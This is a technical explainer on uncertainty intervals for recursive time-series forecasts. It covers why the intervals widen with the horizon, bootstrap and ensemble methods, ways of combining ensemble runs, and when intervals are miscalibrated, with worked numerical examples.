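# Uncertainty intervals for recursively generated forecasts: why they widen with the horizon and when they are miscalibrated

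## What is a recursive forecast, and what does its interval promise?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly sales. Many forecasting models predict only the next value of a series. To predict further ahead, a forecaster can feed that prediction back into the same model as if it were a measurement, predict the following value, and repeat as needed. The result is a recursive forecast, also called an iterated or autoregressive forecast.

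A single number for each future step does not show how wrong it may be. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the example of a sales manager deciding how much stock to manufacture. The manager risks high inventory costs by making too much and lost sales by making too little, and one "target" figure does not help to weigh those risks. Forecasters therefore attach a range to each step, for instance one meant to contain the outcome with 80% probability. For a recursive forecast, these ranges usually widen for steps further ahead, and they often contain more or less than 80% of outcomes.

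### One step, repeated

The model behind a recursive forecast covers a single step:

y(t+1) = f(y(t), y(t−1), …) + ε(t+1)

Here y(t) is the value at time t, and f is a rule that predicts the next value from recent ones. The last term, ε, is the innovation, the part of the step that the past does not determine. Textbooks often call it the error term, though Chatfield points out that it is not an error in the usual sense. A forecaster with exactly the right f would still miss by ε.

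The rule f can be a line of arithmetic or a large neural network. In a small example from R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models* (2017), f is a network with four hidden nodes that takes the last eight values as input. R Documentation's *nnetar* describes the software for such models, which trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their forecasts. The software trains them only for one-step forecasting and computes forecasts for later steps recursively.

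Suppose a rule forecasts the next value as half the latest value, plus three tenths of the value before it, plus 10. The last two observations were 60 and then 70, and the next three innovations turn out to be +4, +1 and +2.

| Steps ahead | Calculation | Forecast | Innovation | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 10 | 63.00 | +4 | 67.00 | 4.00 |
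| 2 | 0.5 × 63 + 0.3 × 70 + 10 | 62.50 | +1 | 65.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 62.5 + 0.3 × 63 + 10 | 60.15 | +2 | 64.85 | 4.70 |

By the third step, both inputs are forecasts rather than observations. The forecasts are drifting towards 50, the long-run average of this series. The third innovation accounts for 2 of the final error of 4.7. The other 2.7 comes from the first two innovations, which changed the real series but could not change the forecast.

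In this example the forecaster had the true f, so the forecast error came entirely from the innovations. A rule fitted to data is also somewhat wrong, and the recursion carries its mistakes forward in the same way, because each one becomes part of the next input. Forecasters call this error accumulation.

The forecast origin is the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, here the moment of the observation 70. The horizon, h, is the number of steps from the origin to the outcome. The same outcome can be forecast from different origins, at different horizons, and these forecasts should have different intervals.

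### Direct and block forecasts

A direct forecast avoids the feedback by using a separate model for each horizon, with only observed values as inputs. According to *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011), it does not accumulate errors, but it needs as many models as there are steps. Because each model runs without the others' predictions, the forecast can also be a broken curve.

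Direct forecasting removes the feedback but not the innovations. Substituting the example's rule into itself gives a direct rule for three steps ahead: 0.425 times the latest value, plus 0.165 times the one before, plus 20.5. This rule gives the same forecast, 60.15, and has the same error, 4.7. The two approaches differ only when f is imperfect, which in practice it always is.

A third design is the block forecast, in which one model outputs many future steps in a single pass. Most time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections of series and can be applied to new ones without refitting, now work this way. Kim, Lee and Song (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, note that two prominent ones, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, largely forecast directly and feed predictions back only when the user requests more steps than one pass can produce.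 The models in *Timestral* (2026), which lead several forecasting benchmarks, output up to 1,024 steps per pass. To forecast further ahead, a model can produce several blocks in turn, using the medians of earlier blocks as inputs to later ones. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) describes such a scheme as direct within the block and recursive across blocks. Feeding predictions back can therefore degrade the forecast only from the second block onwards.

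The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes other mixtures, including hybrids that make a recursive forecast and then correct it with a direct model of its errors. It also describes one-step models fitted by minimising the error several steps ahead, so that they are trained for the multi-step forecasts they will make.

None of these designs is best everywhere. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026) rate recursion poorly in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, arguing that it has neither low bias nor low variance. Yet in their own simulations of a linear process with heavy noise, recursion had a lower total error than the method they propose. A one-step model is likely to have the right form in such a case, and a forecaster loses little accuracy by iterating a model of the right form. Recursion can also forecast any number of steps ahead, whereas an ordinary direct or block model covers only the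 horizons it was trained for.

Kim and colleagues tested the choice on Chronos-2, dividing its horizon into patches of 16 steps. A horizon of 11 patches can be split into successive passes in 1,024 ways. None of the fixed splits they tried beat a single pass. Choosing a split for each series after seeing the outcomes improved accuracy by 3.25% across the benchmark and by 9.13% on the tasks with the longest horizons. A selector that could not see the outcomes improved accuracy by 0.20% and 0.68%, respectively. So feeding predictions back sometimes helps, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

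### What the interval claims

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, called its nominal level. Forecasters usually build one from quantiles, where a quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.

If the innovations in the worked example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6, a tenth of them fall below −7.7 and a tenth above +7.7. The 80% interval for the next value therefore runs from 55.3 to 70.7, which contains the outcome, 67. An interval for a later step must also account for the innovations before that step, and forecasters often do this by simulating many possible futures.

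An 80% interval should miss the outcome one time in five, and only a long run of forecasts can show whether it does. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. Intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches the nominal level, overconfident when they contain too few outcomes, and underconfident when they contain too many. If there are several horizons, the intervals should be calibrated at each one, because, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes, too much coverage at some horizons can cancel out too little at others when an evaluator pools them.

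The claim also applies to only one value at a time. Chatfield considers a company that forecasts sales for each month of the coming year, with a 95% interval for every month. The chance that at least one month's sales fall outside their interval is much greater than 5%, so the twelve intervals together do not form a 95% band for the year. The chance would be 46% if misses in different months were independent, but successive errors of a recursive forecast are related, as the table shows, so the true figure differs.

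People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals, and Chatfield notes that some textbooks call prediction intervals "confidence intervals". A confidence interval estimates a fixed but unknown quantity, such as an average or one of the coefficients in f. For example, after 10,000 rolls of a die, a 95% confidence interval for the average roll is only about 0.07 wide and lies near 3.5. A 95% prediction interval for the next roll still has to run from 1 to 6, because leaving out even one face would lower its probability to 83%. More rolls shrink the confidence interval towards zero width but don't change the prediction interval. Anyone who puts a confidence interval around a forecast of a noisy series and reads it as a prediction interval will be badly overconfident.

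Calibration alone does not make an interval useful. In the worked example, the long-run spread of the series gives an 80% range from 38.5 to 61.5. A forecaster who gave that range every day, without looking at the data, would have 80% coverage over the years. But on a day when the latest value is 70, the range has only about a 40% chance of containing the next value. It is also 50% wider than the one-step interval that uses the recent observations.

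Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compared two such forecasters in a simulation. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that varied randomly from draw to draw. An ideal forecaster knew the mean each time. A "climatological" forecaster, named after forecasting from historical weather records, ignored it and always stated the long-run distribution. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of outcomes and were 3.29 wide. The climatological forecaster's contained 90.7% and were 4.65 wide. Their coverage was almost the same, although only the ideal forecaster used information specific to each draw.

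The two differ in sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters make their distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make an interval sharper by shrinking it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to foundation models and report interval widths alongside calibration errors.

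### Where the uncertainty comes from

A forecast interval reflects only the uncertainties its maker included. Peter Ellis, in *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016), lists five sources of error in a statistical forecast. A confidence interval usually accounts for only one of them, the estimation of parameters, whereas a prediction interval should ideally account for all five. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), gives a slightly different five, following the econometricians Clements and Hendry: shocks (innovations), estimated parameters, a wrong model, a mismeasured starting state, and changes in the economy itself. This list applies to any series if the last item is broadened to changes in the world.

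More data would reduce only some of these. Wolff and colleagues split the expected squared error at each horizon into noise, squared bias and estimation variance. The noise comes from the innovations and typically grows with the horizon. Extra history doesn't remove it, but a new input can sometimes remove some of it, because what counts as an innovation depends on what the forecaster can observe. The climatological forecaster above faced a variance of 2 and the ideal forecaster a variance of 1, only because the ideal forecaster saw the centre.

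The estimation variance comes from uncertainty in the parameters, and a longer record reduces it. Chatfield reports that the effect of parameter uncertainty on coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. He thinks this effect is usually small compared with the other sources of uncertainty. It can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters at long horizons.

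Uncertainty about the choice of model is harder to reduce. More data can help an analyst distinguish between candidate models, but it can't supply a model that nobody has thought of. Chatfield describes a case in which the statistician David Draper compared forecasts of the 1990 oil price from ten econometric models, using data up to 1980. The forecasts often differed greatly, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Analysts normally count only the uncertainty that remains after they have chosen a model, which Draper estimated was only about 20% of the total in this case.

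The same problem arises in another form with foundation models. *Timestral* treats a forecast as an average over all the processes that could have produced the observed series, so the interval should reflect both the noise in each process and the uncertainty about which process produced the series. The training data determine which processes count as plausible. If those data contain too little unpredictable variation, the model will be overconfident, and giving it a longer history of the series may not correct this.

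Better measurement at the forecast origin reduces uncertainty about the starting state, but another decade of old records does little to reduce it. Statistical offices revise economic figures after publication, so a forecaster may start from a value that later turns out to be wrong. The Reserve Bank paper notes that such a mistake causes persistent forecast errors. Weather forecasters have long allowed for uncertainty in the starting state by running their models from many slightly altered versions of the current atmosphere.

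Change in the world is the hardest of the five to put into an interval. Chatfield's examples are the oil crisis of 1973 and the Gulf war of 1990, which abruptly altered the behaviour of many economic series. A longer record may show how often such breaks have happened, but it gives little indication of when the next will come or how large it will be, and a model fitted to observations from before a break can be wrong about the period after it. In macroeconomic forecasting, Clements and Hendry found that the most persistent errors came from shifts in a series' underlying level, whether because the economy had changed or because the model had been wrong about it.

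## How are intervals built from repeated runs?

Forecasters usually represent these uncertainties in an interval by running the forecast many times and changing something at random each time. The runs form an ensemble, and the interval comes from its spread, which can reflect only what changes between runs. One forecaster may draw new innovations for each run. Another may retrain the model, on altered data or from a different random start, or switch off random parts of a neural network. Both might report an interval "from 100 runs", but the intervals would reflect different sources of uncertainty and could differ greatly in width.

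### Sample paths from one fitted model

A sample path is one simulated future. To make one, the forecaster adds a random innovation to the one-step forecast, feeds the sum back as if it were the next observation, and repeats this up to the last horizon.

The rule in the earlier worked example forecasts 63 for the next value. If the first random draw is −3, adding it to the forecast gives 60 as the first value on the path. The next forecast is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 10 = 61, and a draw of +5 gives 66. The third forecast is 0.5 × 66 + 0.3 × 60 + 10 = 61, and a draw of +1 gives 62. A second path, with draws of +7, −2 and −4, has the values 70, 64 and 59. After 1,000 such paths there are 1,000 values at each horizon, and their quantiles give the interval for that horizon.

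For a linear rule with normal innovations, a formula gives the same interval without simulation. According to R-bloggers, no such formula is available for a neural network, so the R function nnetar simulates 1,000 paths by default. It draws the innovations either from a normal distribution or from the model's own residuals, which are the differences between past observations and the model's one-step forecasts of them. Resampled residuals keep a skewed or heavy-tailed shape that a normal distribution would miss, but the simulation can then never draw an innovation larger than the largest residual in the record.

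Because the simulation is slow, nnetar computes intervals only when the user requests them. Its successor in the tidyverts packages simulates 5,000 paths by default. If the user turns simulation off, the forecast distribution has no spread.

The nnetar function gives the innovations the same spread at every step. This is a poor assumption for many series, including the Canadian lynx counts in the R-bloggers example, so the example first transforms the counts to make the errors roughly equal in size. In *DeepAR*, Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) let the network learn the spread instead. They train one recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on many related series, such as the sales of different products. At each step the network outputs a distribution for the next value, so the spread can differ between steps and between products. The forecaster draws a value from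 this distribution and feeds it back into the network to get the distribution for the following step. Salinas and colleagues compute their quantiles from 200 paths sampled this way.

Sample paths also preserve the relation between steps, which separate intervals lose. Nixtla, a forecasting software company, gives the example of hourly electricity prices. A buyer can't work out from hourly intervals how likely the price is to stay above $70 for three hours in a row, but can estimate it by counting the paths in which it does. Salinas and colleagues tested whether the relation between steps matters by shuffling each step's draws among the paths. This left each step's values, and so its interval, unchanged, but forecasts of totals over several steps became less well calibrated. Not all software makes its paths by recursion. Nixtla's program forecasts quantiles for every step, then links them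 into paths using correlations estimated from past data.

All the paths use the same fitted rule f, so their spread doesn't include uncertainty about f. Peter Ellis notes on freerangestats.info that standard time-series intervals typically account only for the innovations, while standard regression intervals also account for other sources of uncertainty. In the lynx example, nnetar averages the outputs of its 20 networks before adding an innovation, so differences between the networks' outputs don't add to the spread of the paths.

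### Refits on resampled data

To include the uncertainty in f, a forecaster needs to know how different the fitted rule would have been if the same process had produced another record. The bootstrap is a statistical method for making artificial data sets from a single real one. For independent measurements, it draws observations at random, with replacement. In a time series this would destroy the order that f depends on, so forecasters resample the residuals and use the fitted model to build a new series from them.

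Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, apply this idea to models in which the next value is a nonlinear function of recent values plus an innovation. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the model to the real series and collect the residuals. Simulate sample paths, and take their mean or median at the chosen horizon as the forecast.
2. Starting from a random stretch of the real series, run the fitted model forward with resampled residuals until the artificial series is as long as the real one.
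3. Fit the model again, to the artificial series.
4. Return to the latest real observations. From there, simulate one future with the original model, and forecast the same horizon with the refit.
5. Record the simulated outcome minus the refit's forecast.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. For a 95% interval, add the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the recorded differences to the forecast from step 1.

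In step 4, the original model stands in for the real process and the refit stands in for a forecaster's estimate of it, so the recorded differences include estimation error as well as innovations. Wu and Politis call an interval "pertinent" if it reflects the variability of the estimated model in this way. They compare it with the simple quantile interval, which comes from the sample paths of one fit. The coverage of both intervals approaches the nominal level as the record grows, but the simple interval usually contains too few outcomes when the record is short.

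Wu and Politis also replace fitted residuals with predictive residuals. A fitted residual is the difference between an observation and the forecast of a model whose training data included that observation. Because fitting pulls the model towards each point, these residuals are on average smaller than the true innovations, and they can be much smaller when a network overfits. To compute a predictive residual, Wu and Politis leave one observation out, fit the model to the rest, and measure how far the omitted observation lies from its forecast.

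In a linear regression with 5 coefficients and 50 observations, fitted residuals are about a tenth smaller than predictive ones, and the innovations are typically in between. Predictive residuals are slightly larger than the innovations because they include the error of a model fitted without that observation. A real forecast contains that error too, so the excess is useful. With hundreds of observations, leaving one out hardly changes the fit, so the two kinds of residual are nearly equal.

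Wu and Politis tested the intervals on seven simulated processes, using 5,000 series for each process and record length. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals five steps ahead for the process where the methods did worst. Its last column comes from simulating the true model, which a real forecaster would not have.

| Observations | Simple interval, fitted residuals | Simple interval, predictive residuals | Pertinent interval, fitted residuals | Pertinent interval, predictive residuals | True model known |
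|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.3% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| 400 | 93.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

Together, the two changes recover about half of the missing coverage at 50 observations. At 400 observations, the methods differ by less than the experiment's sampling error, so a forecaster with a long record and a small model gains little from the extra work.

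Width alone doesn't explain the remaining shortfall. At 50 observations, the pertinent intervals with predictive residuals contained fewer outcomes than intervals from the true model, even though they were wider on average (7.72 against 7.23). An interval based on a poor estimate of the model can have the wrong centre, or be too wide for one series and too narrow for another. For another of the seven processes, the same method's coverage at five steps was within about one percentage point of the nominal level, but its intervals were 60% wider than those from the true model. Wu and Politis also redrew simulations in which a badly estimated model produced abnormally large or small forecasts, so their results leave out some of the worst failures.

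In these tests, the forecasting equation had the correct form and only its coefficients were unknown. Dadhe and Engell (2005), in *Assessing the Predictions of Dynamic Neural Networks*, used a similar bootstrap for neural networks that predict chemical processes. They generated 199 artificial series and trained a network on each. Each network then produced one path with random errors, and the interval came directly from the quantiles of the 199 values.

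With normal errors, 95% intervals from a single network contained 91.1% of outcomes five steps ahead and 89.9% at 20 steps. The refits raised coverage to 95.6% and 92.0%. When the errors came from a mixture of two normal distributions, the refits moved coverage further from 95%, raising it from 94.4% to 96.9% at five steps and from 97.8% to 98.2% at 20. The test was favourable because the simulated process was itself a network with two hidden neurons, like the networks that Dadhe and Engell fitted to it.

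Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, extend the method to more flexible models, which estimate f by averaging nearby observations instead of assuming an equation. Averaging flattens peaks and troughs in f, and this bias does not cancel out across the refits. Politis and Wu show that a multi-step interval is pertinent only if the bias is corrected.

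Refitting also takes a lot of computation. Wu and Politis refitted the model 1,000 times for each interval in their simulations, and each refit needed its own set of simulated paths. Predictive residuals require one more fit for every observation. Fitting a model this many times is feasible for an equation with a few coefficients, but not for a network that takes days to train.

### Refits that differ only in the random seed

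Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield fitted various networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers and found that training could stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Two seeds can therefore produce different rules from the same data. Machine-learning researchers call a set of networks refitted with different seeds a deep ensemble.

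To build an interval this way, the forecaster trains the same network on the same data with several seeds, simulates sample paths from each refit, and combines the paths. If each refit is instead run once, without innovations, the spread reflects only how much the networks disagree about the expected value. For a noisy series, this makes the interval far too narrow, just as a confidence interval for a die's average roll is too narrow to predict the next roll.

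Each path should also use the same refit at every step. Suppose the series does not revert to a mean, and each refit adds a constant error per step, with a standard deviation of 0.75 across refits. After four steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 3. If the simulation picked a new refit at every step, some errors would cancel and the standard deviation would be only 1.5.

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks (2023)* distinguishes two sources of variation in a trained network. Data variability comes from which training set was drawn. Procedural variability comes from the random initial weights and data order, and would remain even with infinite data. Refitting with different seeds keeps the data fixed, so the spread of the refits doesn't show how much f would change if it were trained on another record. The bootstrap estimates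 that change.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the common methods generally share this weakness, since each captures only part of the variation. Measuring both parts takes a nested experiment. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty (2025)* describes one for classification networks rather than forecasting networks, in which B networks are trained on the full data and B more on each of B resampled data sets. Even with B = 10, that means training 110 networks.

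### Dropout left on at forecast time

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Forecasters normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each run uses a different part of the network and gives a somewhat different forecast, so they can make any number of runs after training the network once.

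Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed randomly switching off a network's units at prediction time in 2016, to approximate drawing its weights from a distribution that describes the uncertainty about them. For a recursive forecast, a forecaster can choose which units to switch off once per path, keep them off for the whole path, and add an innovation at every step.

The resulting spread depends partly on the share of units switched off, which is an arbitrary choice. Switching off a larger share generally makes the runs disagree more, even though the data are the same. If the share stays fixed as the record grows, the disagreement may not shrink at the same rate as the real uncertainty. Dropout therefore produces some variation between models with little computation, but the size of that variation needs to be checked against outcomes.

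The table compares the four methods, assuming that the forecaster draws innovations in all of them.

| What changes between runs | Uncertainty included | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations only | Innovations | All uncertainty about the fitted model |
| Innovations and training data | Innovations; estimation from a limited record | Errors common to all refits, such as a wrong form of model |
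| Innovations and random seed | Innovations; randomness of training | The effect of having only one record; errors common to all refits |
| Innovations and dropped units | Innovations; a rough allowance for uncertain weights | Much of the effect of having only one record; errors common to all runs |

None of these methods accounts for errors in measuring the starting state or for later changes in the world. Weather forecasters handle measurement errors by running forecasts from perturbed starting states. The methods can be combined. For example, giving each bootstrap refit its own random seed includes variability from both the data and the fitting procedure.

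### Combining the refits

Suppose many refits each give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for the same future value. The centres of these distributions are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.75. There are two common ways to combine these distributions into one 80% interval.

The forecaster can pool the draws from all the refits and take the quantiles of the whole set. The pooled draws have a variance of 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the interval extends 1.28 × 1.25 = 1.60 on either side of the middle.

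The alternative is to find the 10% and 90% quantiles of each refit separately, and then take the median of each quantile across the refits. Each refit's quantiles lie 1.28 below and above its own centre, so the combined interval extends only 1.28 on either side of the median centre, however far apart the centres are. Unlike pooling, this method leaves the disagreement between refits out of the interval's width.

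Most research on this choice averages each quantile rather than taking its median, but the two agree in the example below. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) compares quantile averaging with pooling for two forecasts centred on 7 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on 8.5 with the same standard deviation. Pooling gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.8, in which values near 8.5 are less likely than values near 7 or 10.

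Which interval has the right coverage depends on how far the middle of the ensemble tends to be from the true centre and on what each refit's standard deviation of 1 already includes. The table below shows three cases for the first example.

| Situation | Standard deviation of outcomes around the ensemble's middle | Coverage with median quantiles | Coverage with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle is typically as wrong as the refits are far apart | 1.25 | 69% | 80% |
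| The refits' errors cancel, and the innovations have a standard deviation of 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 89% |
| The refits' errors cancel, and each refit's standard deviation already allows for its own error | 0.66 | 95% | 98% |

The first row describes bootstrap refits when the method works well. The refits then scatter around the original fit roughly as the original fit scatters around the truth, so the interval should include the variation among them. Pooling, as Dadhe and Engell did, is correct in this case.

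The second row is closer to a large ensemble of seeds with plenty of training data. Errors from random initialization mostly cancel in the middle of the ensemble, but pooling the runs adds them back.

In the third row, each refit is calibrated by itself. Its variance of 1 includes 0.75² for its own error. That error cancels in the ensemble, leaving a variance of 0.4375 and a standard deviation of 0.66. Even median quantiles then give intervals that are too wide, and pooling makes them wider. This agrees with a theoretical result Schulz and Lerch cite, that pooling different calibrated forecasts produces an uncalibrated one.

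Schulz and Lerch found that combining quantiles worked better than pooling in their simulations and a case study of wind gusts. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts (2021)* had already averaged quantiles across ten refits of each network, because averaging probabilities tends to give underconfident forecasts. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression (2021)* traces quantile averaging to work by the biologist Vincent in 1912 and notes that simple versions have won several forecasting competitions.

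This evidence may not carry over to recursive forecasts. The wind-gust networks learned to output a distribution for the outcome itself, so each refit's training already accounted for its typical errors. A recursive model's sample paths usually use innovations fitted one step ahead, which does not ensure the right spread at step 20. If each refit is overconfident at that horizon, the extra width from pooling may bring coverage closer to the nominal level. A forecaster can find out only by checking both kinds of interval against held-out outcomes.

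Pooling also keeps the complete paths, so the forecaster can use them for totals and other quantities that span several steps. The median quantiles give only a range for each step. Averaging the paths themselves would be a mistake because the innovations would cancel, shrinking the interval as the number of paths grew.

Neither approach can account for an error that all the refits share. Refits on the same data learn from the same unusual years, and they usually have the same inputs and structure. Suppose that in the first example this common error has a standard deviation of 1, in addition to the innovations and the disagreement of 0.75 between refits. With many refits, the disagreement averages out in the middle but the common error remains, so outcomes scatter around the middle with a standard deviation of 1.41. The pooled 80% interval then contains only 74% of them. The ensemble's spread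 is the same whether the common error is large or zero, so it can't be used to detect the error, and training more refits doesn't change this.

Resampling the data reveals the part of this common error that comes from chance features of a single record, but not a bias that recurs in every refit. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate such a bias with an artificial curve that oscillates steeply in one region, where the data contain almost no noise. They trained an ensemble of networks with regularisation, which favours smoother functions. The networks all missed the true curve in this region in a similar way, so their disagreement stayed low. Their noise estimates rose instead, because each network fitted its own errors as noise.

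The higher noise estimate widens the interval, which partly makes up for the bias. But in a recursive forecast, the simulation draws this "noise" anew at each step and many of the draws cancel, whereas a systematic error can push every step in the same direction.

### How many runs are needed?

Suppose that n runs and the eventual outcome are exchangeable, which means that the outcome behaves statistically like one more run. Each of the n + 1 values is then equally likely to be the largest. The outcome lies above all the runs with probability 1/(n + 1), and below all of them with the same probability. The range from the lowest run to the highest therefore contains it with probability

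1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

For 10 runs this is 9/11, or 82%. For 20 runs it is 19/21, or 90.5%, the level at which Schulz and Lerch evaluated their intervals. The range reaches 95% only with 39 runs. Small ensembles are common when each run needs its own training. The wind-gust networks and a neural network for forecasting fertility each had ten refits.

Software may still report a "95%" interval from ten runs, usually by interpolating between the two lowest values and between the two highest. That interval lies inside the range of the runs, so it has a less than 82% chance of containing the outcome. The 82% is an average over possible sets of ten runs, and the chance that the range contains the outcome varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

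If we assume a shape for the distribution, the interval can extend beyond the lowest and highest runs. If the runs and the outcome follow the same normal distribution, the mean of ten runs plus or minus 2.37 times their standard deviation contains the outcome 95% of the time. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because ten runs give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. If the real distribution has heavier tails, the interval will generally contain the outcome less than 95% of the time.

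With more runs, the forecaster can leave out the extremes. The interval from the k-th lowest of n runs to the k-th highest contains the outcome with probability 1 − 2k/(n + 1). With 199 runs, the number Dadhe and Engell used, the interval from the fifth lowest to the fifth highest contains the outcome with probability of exactly 95%.

Quantiles estimated from many sample paths still have some sampling error. With 1,000 paths, the share of future values below an estimated 97.5% quantile has a standard error of √(0.975 × 0.025/1,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. For a normal distribution, this moves the end of the interval by about 0.08 standard deviations. In the worked example, where the innovations have a standard deviation of 6, the upper end of the one-step 95% interval would typically be off by about 0.5. The error would be more than twice as large with DeepAR's 200 paths, and less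 than half as large with 5,000. A 90% quantile is easier to estimate because more paths fall near it, and its error with 1,000 paths is about 0.05 standard deviations.

Extra paths can't replace extra refits. If 1,000 paths come from ten refits, they contain many innovations but only ten versions of the model. A standard deviation estimated from ten values typically has an error of about 24%. In the pooling example, the refits' centres might seem to have a standard deviation of 0.57 or 0.93 instead of 0.75, which would make the half-width 1.48 or 1.75 instead of 1.60. One hundred refits with ten paths each would keep the total at 1,000 paths and reduce this error to about 7%. The added computation is mainly in training, since running the finished networks is comparatively fast. Dadhe and Engell point out that training can be done in advance.

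## Why do intervals widen with the horizon, and how fast?

How much an innovation widens the intervals for later steps depends on how its effect on the series changes over time. The effect fades within a few steps in some series, but in others it is permanent or even grows.

### A recursion for the variance

Suppose that f uses only the latest value and that the forecaster knows it exactly. Let e(h) be the outcome minus the forecast at horizon h. One step later, the outcome is f of the real value plus a new innovation, while the forecast is f of the previous forecast. The two inputs differ by e(h). If this difference is small, f turns it into about a × e(h), where a is the slope of f near the forecast:

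e(h+1) ≈ a·e(h) + ε

The new innovation is independent of the earlier ones, so the variances add. If V(h) is the variance of the forecast error at horizon h, and s² is the variance of one innovation, then

V(h+1) ≈ a²·V(h) + s²

The first step has V(1) = s². Every later step multiplies the existing variance by a² and adds another s². If f is a straight line, this relation is exact and the slope is the same everywhere, so repeating the recursion gives

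V(h) = s²(1 − a^(2h)) / (1 − a²), or h·s² if a = 1

Statisticians call a series with a straight-line f a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), and usually write the slope as φ. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error, √V(h), for s = 1. If the innovations are normal, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the forecast.

| Steps ahead | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.9 | Slope 1 (random walk) | Slope 1.1 |
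|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.75 |
| 15 | 1.15 | 2.25 | 3.87 | 8.85 |
| 30 | 1.15 | 2.29 | 5.48 | 38.0 |
| Limit | 1.15 | 2.29 | none | none |

With a slope between −1 and 1, the series tends to return to its long-run mean, and the effect of old innovations fades as new ones arrive. The forecast-error variance therefore approaches s²/(1 − a²), the long-run variance of the series. Far enough ahead, the best possible interval is nearly as wide as the climatological forecaster's. At a slope of 0.9, the variance passes half of its limit at the fourth step and 95% of it at the fifteenth.

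A slope of 0.99 is hard to tell from a slope of 1 over short horizons. At step 15 the standard deviation of the forecast error is 3.62, compared with 3.87 for a random walk. By step 100 it is 6.6, compared with 10. A forecaster who misjudges how persistent a series is may therefore notice the mistake only at long horizons.

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an innovation. The effect of each innovation never fades, so the variance of the forecast error is proportional to the horizon, and the interval's width is proportional to the square root of the horizon. An interval 16 steps ahead is four times as wide as one that is one step ahead.

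With a slope above 1, each step magnifies the existing errors, and the standard deviation soon grows by a nearly constant percentage per step. This growth can't continue indefinitely if the system's values are bounded. Once the errors are large, f curves too much between the forecast and the outcome for the linear approximation to hold. The interval's width then levels off near the range of values that the system covers in the long run.

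Chaotic systems behave this way even without innovations, because they magnify any error in the starting state. In the baker's map, a simple example that Smith discusses in *Local optimal prediction* (1994), an error in one direction doubles at every step. An error of a thousandth of the system's range therefore grows to the full range in about ten steps, and halving the initial error delays this by only one step. The atmosphere also magnifies small errors. In an AR(1) with a slope of 0.9, by contrast, an error in the starting value shrinks by 10% per step.

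How fast intervals should widen differs across economic series. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, compared six models, including an AR(1) and a random walk, on annual data for ten variables from many countries. They found that at horizons of 10 and 25 years, the AR(1) was reasonably well calibrated for variables that plausibly return to a mean, as was the random walk for variables that plausibly do not. None of the six models appeared well calibrated at 50 years.

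### Rules with a longer memory

Many rules use more than one past value, so a single slope doesn't describe them. For linear models, Dufour (2008) gives a formula that adds up the later effects of an innovation. In the worked example, an innovation of 1 raises the following value by 0.5, the one after that by 0.55, and the next by 0.425. If d₁, d₂ and so on stand for these effects, then

V(h) = s²(1 + d₁² + d₂² + … + d²(h−1))

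where the last term is the square of the effect after h − 1 steps. With s = 6, the standard deviations for the first three steps are 6.0, 6.7 and 7.5, and the limit is 9.0. The 80% intervals run from 55.3 to 70.7, from 53.9 to 71.1, and from 50.6 to 69.7.

Errors at neighbouring horizons share most of their innovations, so they tend to be high or low together. In an AR(1) with a slope of 0.9, the errors five and six steps ahead have a correlation of 0.86.

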